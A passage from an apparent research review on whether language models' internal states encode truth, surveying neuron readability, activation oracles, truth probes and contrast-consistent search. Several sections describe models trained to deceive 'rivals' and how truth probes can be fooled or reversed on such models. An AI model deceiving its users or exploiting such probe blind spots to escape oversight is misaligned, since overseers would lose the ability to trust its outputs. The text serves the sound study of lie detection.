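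inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models did need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if we could read every one of these neurons, no one could take in a list of 286,000 of them for a single word. Some tasks need far fewer, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

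Another objection is that a description that works on ordinary text may not cover unexpected situations. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for looking inside models was to anticipate what they do in such situations.

Each neuron changes an embedding by adding a fixed vector, determined by the weights, multiplied by the neuron's activation. This matters for stability because the context decides how strongly the neuron fires, but not the direction of the vector it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore studied what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. They translated the vectors into words with the J-lens, which estimates how a vector at one layer would affect the model's final choice of words and is described in *A review of Anthropic's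 global workspace paper*.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks muddled if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both contexts. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. What a neuron added also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

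Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread out, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This is hard to reconcile with the view that information stored across many shared parts must be unreadable.

Embeddings could have superposition even if neurons did not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the embeddings but not in the neurons, partly because the embeddings need more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and all 458,752 neurons add their vectors to embeddings with only 4,096 dimensions. By the formula above, that many directions could in principle all have pairwise cosines within about 0.11 of zero, though a trained model need not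 arrange them that way.

### Concepts and beliefs

Chalmers's point that active concepts do not amount to a belief applies to readable neurons too. The neuron that adds "John" shows that a model is about to use a name, but not whether the model believes that John wrote the fourth Gospel.

*J-Space*, an article about the J-lens, suggests three requirements for a claim to have found the representation of a concept: a way to identify it, evidence that it affects what the model does, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. These are sensible requirements for a belief too, but the representation of a mere concept can meet them all.

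Readable neurons do not make probes unnecessary either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmfulness is more like a topic than truth is, so there is little reason to expect neurons alone to detect truth any better.

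Another approach is to have a language model put an embedding into words. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained "activation oracles," which take a model's embeddings as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike a list of active concepts, an answer can express a whole proposition.

However, an oracle's output can also reflect what the oracle learned in its own training. If it receives an embedding from "The earth is flat" and outputs that the text makes a false claim about the earth's shape, the information that the claim is false may come from the oracle rather than the embedding. One solution is to test the oracle on facts that only the other model could have learned. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models that had received extra training on, for example, biographies of invented people. Their oracles could recover some of this information even when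 it did not appear in the text the model was processing.

Viswanath used another tool of this kind, developed by Anthropic, to examine the parts of Llama-70B's embeddings that the J-lens does not cover. These parts matter because the J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to an Anthropic passage that Viswanath quotes. Viswanath inserted concepts into Llama's embeddings and reports that the part the J-lens does not cover affected the model even when the model denied that anything was there. This is one person's informal result, but it suggests that descriptions of embeddings can reveal things that a model does not report.

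One can check a description of an embedding by having another model rebuild the embedding from the words alone. This is a good test of whether the description captures the topic, but a much weaker test of whether it captures a belief. If the original is 3t + 10u₁ and the rebuilt version is −3t + 10u₁, the two have a cosine similarity of 0.83 but opposite truth values. To read a belief, we need to find what differs between the embeddings of statements the model takes to be true and those it takes to be false, even if that difference is a small part of the embedding.

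## What a probe has found: truth or something that coincides with it

To train a probe for truth, researchers first label statements as true or false. A probe that reproduces those labels may be detecting truth or only something that coincides with it. "Paris is in France" is true, most people believe it, it sounds like something one would read, and a teacher would accept it as an answer. "Paris is in Italy" has none of these four properties. A probe trained on such statements would get the same score whichever property it had picked up, and more statements of the same kind would not show which one it was. This is an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well.

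### Why labels limit what a probe can learn

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to one in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a program may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. It will then classify a cow on a beach as a camel. The obvious remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand.

That remedy is harder to apply to truth, because researchers can reliably label only statements whose truth is beyond dispute. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the effects of a minimum wage. The remaining statements tend to be widely believed, found in textbooks and easy to look up, so the need for reliable labels creates much of the overlap between truth and these other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties that would have scored well on the data they used, including "true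 and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X".

Wrong labels make it harder to tell whether a probe has found truth, because a probe learns to predict the labels even where they are wrong. One collection used for probing contains the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is not clearly true. If enough labels followed mistaken popular beliefs, a probe for popular belief would predict the labels better than a probe for truth.

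Models may still have a representation of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, describes one way it could arise. They studied a single-layer toy model, using text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. Telling the two kinds apart helps the model predict what comes next, and it develops a truth direction. Larger models may well develop one for the same reason. But learning to predict text would also favour a direction for whether a statement is the sort of thing reliable sources contain, which in most text nearly coincides with whether it is true.

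### Probes trained on plain statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) presented early evidence that embeddings reveal whether a statement is true. They used OPT-6.7b, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, and 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that knowing one subject's vocabulary would not be enough. The probes did fairly well.

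They also compared their probes with the probability that the model gave to each sentence. This probability was related to the sentence's truth, but it also depended on the sentence's length and on how common its words were. The probes were more reliable, which is some evidence that they had detected more than plausible wording.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. They took embeddings from the last word of each statement at layers 52, 56 and 60, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. Accuracy on a new subject ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capital cities, although the statements about capitals overlapped heavily with the statements about cities in the training data.

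They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. A probe that detects truth should be about as accurate on these as on the originals.

| Subject | Layer | Original statements (%) | Negations (%) | Negations, after extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
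| Scientific facts | 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Scientific facts | 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| Companies | 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies | 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Five of the six probes trained only on statements without negation did worse than chance on negated ones. Negation changed their outputs but did not reliably reverse them, as it would if the probes tracked truth. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negation exactly when it was wrong about the original, which for scientific facts at layer 56 would be about 18% of the time. The probe was right 37% of the time. Some of the shortfalls are also small. With 550 negated statements about companies, luck alone typically shifts accuracy by about two percentage points either way, so 46% is barely distinguishable from chance.

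The last column is stronger evidence against the method. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements, including those whose negations they would use in the test, and on negations from the other subject. Accuracy still reached only 53 to 63%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not elsewhere. The extra training may have contributed to the failure, though, because a probe that has learned to give "The earth orbits the sun" a high readout may also give one to anything that resembles it, including its negation.

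Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered another explanation in *Truth is universal*. They found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they contain no negation and along a different one when they do. The choice of layer may matter too. In a comment on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, a reader reported that layer 22 gave the best results on a newer 80-layer model. That is much earlier in the network than the layers Levinstein and Herrmann had tested.

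### Searching without labels

If labels cause the problem, one solution is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that behaves logically. The method starts with pairs of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the last token's embedding for each statement.

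The two statements in a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in an uninteresting way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" embedding from every "Yes" embedding and the average "No" embedding from every "No" embedding. They then trained a linear probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

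consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the readouts for the two statements in a pair. The consistency penalty is zero when they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement 0.5, so the confidence penalty pushes one readout in each pair towards 0.

The table applies the method to two pairs, with invented readouts.

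| What the probe detects | Earth is flat | Earth is not flat | Earth is round | Earth is not round | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Falsehood | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| Absence of "not" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A probe for falsehood incurs the same penalties as a probe for truth. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. A probe that detects the absence of "not" would also satisfy the penalties, unless subtracting the averages has hidden the wording from it.

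The readouts are not degrees of belief, because training pushes them towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model may be. Readouts of 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair give a confidence penalty of 0.16, while readouts of 0.99 and 0.01 give a penalty of only 0.0001.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten collections of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The method's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the question than the accuracy of the models' answers did.

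Another test put several wrongly answered questions before each new one, to see whether the model would continue with wrong answers. Accuracy held up in most of the models. In UnifiedQA, a model trained for answering questions, it fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. For this one model, the probe was more stable across contexts than the answers were, which is the opposite of what the sceptics would expect. On GPT-J, the only one of the six built like today's chatbots, the probe was right just 61.7% of the time, against 56.0% for the model's answers.

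Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations as the pairs. The penalties were very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 for the probes they reported in detail, but accuracy across their training runs was only 50 to 57%. Accuracy was low because the probe had learned which sentences contained a negation. At layer 56, its readout averaged 0.99 for sentences without a negation and 0.01 for negated sentences, although about half of each group was true.

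Subtracting the averages would largely have prevented this in a linear probe, because the values of w·h then have the same average in both groups. But these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann's linear probes did no better, with accuracies of 53 to 56% at equally low penalties. With a few hundred pairs and thousands of dimensions, a probe can keep both penalties low in many ways without detecting truth.

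### Why coherence cannot single out truth

A better way of hiding the wording would not solve the underlying problem. Levinstein and Herrmann prove this from the rule behind the consistency penalty, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. For any sentence x, the negation of "x is true and commonly believed" is "x is false or not commonly believed", so the probabilities of these two claims also add up to 1. Suppose that the true sentence "Venus is hotter than Mercury" is not commonly believed. A probe that gives it a probability of 0.02 and gives "Venus is not hotter than Mercury" 0.98 is wrong about both, but both its penalties are close to zero. The same reasoning works if we replace "commonly believed" with any other property of a sentence.

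Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some of these alternatives, but a probe that tracks what is true in a consistent novel would still pass.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*: for every way of dividing the questions in two, some probe produces that division and has a perfect score on both penalties. Let h be 1 for questions that have some yes-or-no feature, such as an even number of letters, and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h for each pair has a consistency penalty of (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence penalty is also 0 because one of the two readouts is always 0.

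Their second theorem starts from any probe. For each question where its answer differs from the one we want, we replace both readouts with 1 minus their value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The two readouts still sum to a value the same distance from 1, so the consistency penalty does not change. If we slightly correct the confidence penalty so that it treats high and low readouts alike, the total penalty does not change either. So for any probe, there is another with the same total penalty that gives whatever answers we want.

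The theorems do not show that a linear probe could compute all these features from real embeddings, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that what a probe learns depends on which features are most prominent in the embeddings, with no guarantee that truth will be among them.

### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested this on real models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that also use no labels did well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. The two simpler methods now sorted the prompts by their last word, and so did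 many of the contrast-consistent probes, some perfectly.

A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. All the methods that used no labels then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Each prompt contained Alice's verdict followed by one of the two possible answers, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could have got the same results by checking whether the two words matched. The results therefore don't prove that the model represents what Alice believes.

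In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and Alice gave no opinion about the text in question. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because Alice disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. All the contrast-consistent probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

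Prompt wording that should be irrelevant also affected the results. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. That instruction may help the model find the right answer, but a researcher who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which prompt gives the better probe.

Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements in a pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up study, describes the method's weak point as the implicit assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

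The embeddings still held information about truth, although the methods without labels had found something else. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the embeddings from the Banana and Shed prompts, the positive and negative reviews formed separate groups, but these were less prominent than the groups formed by the two random words. A probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments.

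### When truth and the expected answer always agree

Labels do not solve the problem if they coincide with something else throughout the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a case of perfect coincidence. In each trial of a simple game, the prompt tells a model the value of a flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings the prompt reassigns in each trial, so the letter alone does not show which value the model reported.

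Suppose we train a truth probe on ally trials, where we expect honest answers. On every ally trial, the value of the flag is also the answer the game requires, so the two sets of labels are identical and training on either gives the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". We can't tell from the training data, or from tests on more ally trials, which of the two the probe detects.

An example with two-number embeddings shows what can go wrong. Let the first number be 1 if the flag is 1 and −1 if the flag is 0. Let the second be 3 if the required answer is 1 and −3 if the required answer is 0.

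| User | Flag | Required answer | Embedding | Probe trained on allies, w = (1, 3) | Probe trained on both, w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

A probe trained on allies uses both numbers, because both separate its training examples, but it gives more weight to the second, which is larger. With rivals, the second number indicates the wrong value of the flag, so the probe gets every trial wrong even though the first number is still correct. Training on both kinds of trial shows that only the first number is reliable.

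Jayabahu found this pattern in Google's Gemma-2-9B after training that rewarded it for playing the game well. The model gave a false answer on every rival trial evaluated. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs of the model. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same embeddings.

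An AUROC of 0.006 is a nearly perfect ranking in reverse, which requires something in the embedding that varies with the flag. Scored as a detector of the required answer, the same probe has an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. The low score therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Other studies have reported below-chance scores for truth probes on models that deceive, and Jayabahu does not dispute those scores or claim that they all have the same cause as this one.

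A linear probe that succeeds with both allies and rivals, as the better probe does, must be using something in the embedding that varies with the flag itself, beyond the required answer and the user's identity. Those two facts determine the flag, since one only has to reverse the answer for a rival, but a flat boundary cannot reverse it for rivals and not for allies.

The result held in all ten configurations in Jayabahu's main comparison, which included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The probe trained on both kinds of trial always scored 1.000 on rivals at the final layer. The probe trained on allies usually scored close to zero. But it scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, so identical labels allow a reversal but don't guarantee one.

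### Refitted and frozen probes

The choice of a probe's training data can also make a representation look less stable than it is. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 instructions for handling rivals, without changing its weights. When Jayabahu trained a new truth probe for each instruction, the probes' AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth.

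Jayabahu then trained one probe under a single reference instruction, froze it, and applied it to the other 14 instructions. Its AUROC was never below 0.875, so most of the apparent instability came from the probes. The new and frozen probes differed most on one instruction, where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

The embeddings in this experiment changed with the instructions, consistent with the premise that embeddings change with context, but one fixed direction still ranked the flag's values correctly most of the time. Researchers who refit their probe for every context can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the model or the probe.

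A frozen probe can fail too. Jayabahu took a probe that worked perfectly when the prompt gave the value of the flag and applied it to a task where the model had to work out the value. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a newly trained probe reached 1.000. The information was present, but in a form that the frozen probe could not detect. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both frozen and newly trained probes, which at least shows when they disagree.

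### How much the flag experiments show about belief

The prompt in the main experiment contains the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a copy of that part of the prompt. An embedding that preserves the sentence "The access flag is currently set to 1" resembles a note, which a person can keep without believing what it says. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation and claims only that the information is recoverable.

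The harder task partly meets the objection. Its prompts gave, for example, the lengths of two queues and a rule for setting a bit according to which queue was longer. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance on this task up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas by layer 4 it could read a value given in the prompt. The model apparently had to compute the answer before the probe could find it. A probe trained on two of the four versions of the task also worked on the other two, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28. But no model in these tests deceived rivals reliably when it had to work out the value, so the experiment doesn't show that a consistent deceiver keeps track of a truth it has inferred.

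The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. The method also needs labelled examples of deception, which are hard to get from a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

A probe may also recover information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor predicts the market well by reversing the uncle's forecasts, but the uncle does not believe the reversed forecasts, because he buys shares according to the original ones. A probe can reverse or recombine the contents of an embedding in the same way. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's embeddings along the direction that best revealed the flag, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

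### An argument from Tarski

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe could ever capture truth completely, however good its training data. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Jansma asks what a perfect truth probe should do with this sentence:

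"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

A probe will be wrong about the sentence "This probe scores this sentence FALSE" whichever score it gives. If the score is FALSE, the sentence is true, and if the score is TRUE, the sentence is false. No probe can therefore be right about every sentence of a language in which people can describe the probe. The argument applies to any classifier, since it doesn't depend on directions or the number of dimensions.

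Jansma also tried such sentences on a real probe, trained on 120 statements for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 94% of 36 other statements correctly, but its scores for sentences about its own score followed no sensible pattern. Self-reference alone did not cause this, because the probe classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 solves only part of the problem. The sentence "This sentence is not true" should have a score x equal to 1 − x, so 0.5 works. But no score works for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should get 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should get 0.

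The argument shows that a model cannot be turned into an infallible judge of truth, but it does not rule out beliefs, because beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a probe reads what a model believes. If the probe gives Jansma's first sentence a low score, the sentence is true and the model does not believe it. If the score is high, the model believes something false, and neither outcome is a contradiction.

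People are in the same position. Nobody can correctly believe the sentence "You do not believe this sentence", but we do not conclude that people have no beliefs about Paris. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition, a representation must be mostly right about familiar matters, which do not include sentences about a probe's own score. Jansma accepts that truth probes are useful and compares the situation to that of mathematics, which has succeeded despite similar limits.

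### When a failed probe is evidence of absence

A failed probe is evidence that a state is missing only if the probe would have found the state if it were there. Most of the failures above don't meet this condition. Contrast-consistent search failed on the Banana and Shed prompts, but a probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews from the same model's embeddings. On LLaMA 30b, contrast-consistent search was close to chance at layers where labelled probes correctly classified more than 80% of plain scientific statements. Jayabahu's score of 0.006 came from embeddings on which another probe scored perfectly. In each case, the researchers searched for a property that several features shared, and the procedure found a feature they did not want.

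In Jayabahu's harder task, the probe found nothing up to layer 16, and here it is more likely that the value was really absent. The labels separated the flag from the required answer, and the same kind of probe succeeded on the same model a few layers later. The value was therefore probably not there yet in any form that a linear probe can read, though it might have been present in a more complicated form.

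Levinstein and Herrmann's results on negation are harder to classify. Their first set of probes was trained without negations, so its failure shows mainly that the training data were too narrow. Their second set was trained on negations and still did poorly. That would suggest the model has no representation of truth to find if it happened at every layer and with more varied training data, but they tested only three late layers of one model. Settling the matter would require varying the layer, topic and sentence form separately, and checking whether the model itself can distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If it cannot, the probes may have failed because the model lacks the information, not because of the probing method.

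These identification problems do not support the sceptics' premises about embeddings. In the two-number example, the probe was completely reversed even though there were no hidden dimensions or unlabelled numbers. It was reversed because two different things always agreed in the training examples, and the remedy was to add examples in which they disagree. Researchers can do the same for popular belief, plausible wording and the presence of "not", as long as they can find statements that separate each of these from truth. They cannot do this for alternatives nobody has thought of, so a successful probe remains open to reinterpretation.

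## Whether truth is encoded alike across topics, wordings and layers

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, one decoding method should work across subjects. Several groups have tested this by giving models one statement at a time, with no surrounding conversation.

### One direction for cities, words and numbers

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested three versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on sets of simple statements. Each set had its own template. One was about which countries cities are in, another was about what Spanish words mean, and two compared numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets negated some of these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

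They compared logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, with the difference of means, θ, which is the average embedding of true statements minus that of false ones.

The direction a probe uses to read truth can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. Suppose that a model stores truth along (1, 0) and sentence length along (1, 1). Logistic regression may settle on (1, −1), because its dot product with (1, 1) is 0, which keeps length from affecting the readout. That probe reads truth well, even though its direction differs from (1, 0). The difference between the mean embeddings of true and false statements points along (1, 0) if long sentences are equally common in both groups.

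In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of the training method. The comparisons and translations share almost no vocabulary, so a probe that detected only subject matter would be very unlikely to achieve this.

The probability of the text does not explain the results either. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes classified statements about translations well, where true statements are usually also probable, but did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability conflict. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief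 using such simple statements.

The directions did not always agree. In the 13-billion-weight model, true statements separated from false ones along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", whereas in the largest model they separated along the same direction. Within the 13-billion-weight model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a feature such as "close association" might be responsible. Paris and France are closely associated, and this association accompanies truth in "Paris is in France" but falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

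### Changing the verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether these directions affect what a model writes. Their prompt gave two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for the model to label. They added the direction θ to the embeddings at the end of the third translation if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled θ so that adding it to the embedding of an average false statement made the probe score it like an average true one.

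Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements, the size of the effect is:

effect = (D after the change − D before it) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, a gap of 1.0. If adding θ raises D for false statements to 0.4, a rise of 0.8, the effect is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

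| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
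| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction derived from statements about cities changed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is strong evidence that the two subjects share something the model uses. The table also shows that directions with similar classification accuracy can differ in how strongly they steer the model. In the smaller model, logistic regression classified translations about as well as the difference of means did, but its direction had much less effect on the model's answers.

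The direction in the last row came from text that was neither true nor false, yet it still had an effect of 0.70. This is evidence against treating steering as proof that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark think the close match between truth and probability in the translations may explain the effect.

### Two directions for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a formula for the embeddings of plain and negated statements in *Truth is universal*:

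h ≈ m + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here m is the average embedding for the topic. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

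The product τp is 1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τp = 1, and "Paris is in France" is true. So t_P encodes whether the unnegated claim is true, while t_G encodes whether the whole statement is true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which builds on contrast-consistent search, found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2 that fit this description. One separated statements by their truth, another by the truth of the unnegated claim, and the third by whether they contained a negation.

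The formula explains why probes fail on negations. The difference of means for plain statements points along t_G + t_P, and for negated statements it points along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the two is:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, a probe trained on plain statements also works on negated ones. If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it swaps the true and false labels. The arithmetic in this last case is the same as for Jayabahu's probe that failed on rivals.

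*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, a direction fitted to plain statements reversed on negated ones. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, meaning it usually scored false negated statements above true ones. The general truth direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The directions for plain and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, so t_P, the component that changes sign under negation, was longer than the general direction at the layer tested.

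In *Truth is universal*, a classifier built on t_G at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B was 94% accurate on topics it had not trained on, but only 75% accurate on statements joined with "and" or "or", which were also new to it. After the researchers removed both t_G and t_P from the embeddings, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The embeddings therefore also held information that correlated with truth only on that topic.

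### From one layer to the next

*Truth is universal* used layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine tasks of increasing difficulty. The table gives six of these tasks, with some examples shortened. Its last column shows how much of the variation among the embeddings at layer 25 lay along the truth direction.

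| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable | Share of variation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early layers | 17.0 |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers | 29.3 |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers | 3.3 |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers | 1.1 |
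| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers | 1.0 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, and poorly | 0.5 |

On single facts, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10 they almost always ranked false negations above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe, still trained only on plain statements, classified negations well. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would have concluded that the model encodes the truth of plain and negated statements in opposite ways, although the reversal is gone by layer 20.

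Each direction's share of the truth-related variation changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. The two-dimensional picture is therefore accurate at layer 12, but Poulis and colleagues argue that it describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how the model represents truth.

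Describing what the early probes detect as surface features, such as polarity, seems too dismissive. A probe that detected only the word "not" would perform at chance on plain statements, none of which contain it, but these probes classified new plain statements almost perfectly. By layer 4, the embedding must already encode whether the city and the country match. The most natural interpretation is that the model looks up the underlying claim first and accounts for the negation several layers later.

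Arithmetic fits the same pattern. At layer 12, a probe for sums with one operation had an AUROC of only about 0.65. By layer 25, a probe trained on these sums ranked statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, even though the share of variation for such sums was low (1%).

Probes transferred poorly on counting tasks. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on pairs had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The drop appeared as soon as the list had three cities. With two, the model may not need to count, because it can check whether both are in the named country. Probes trained on sums with two operations also did poorly on sums with three, with an AUROC below 0.65.

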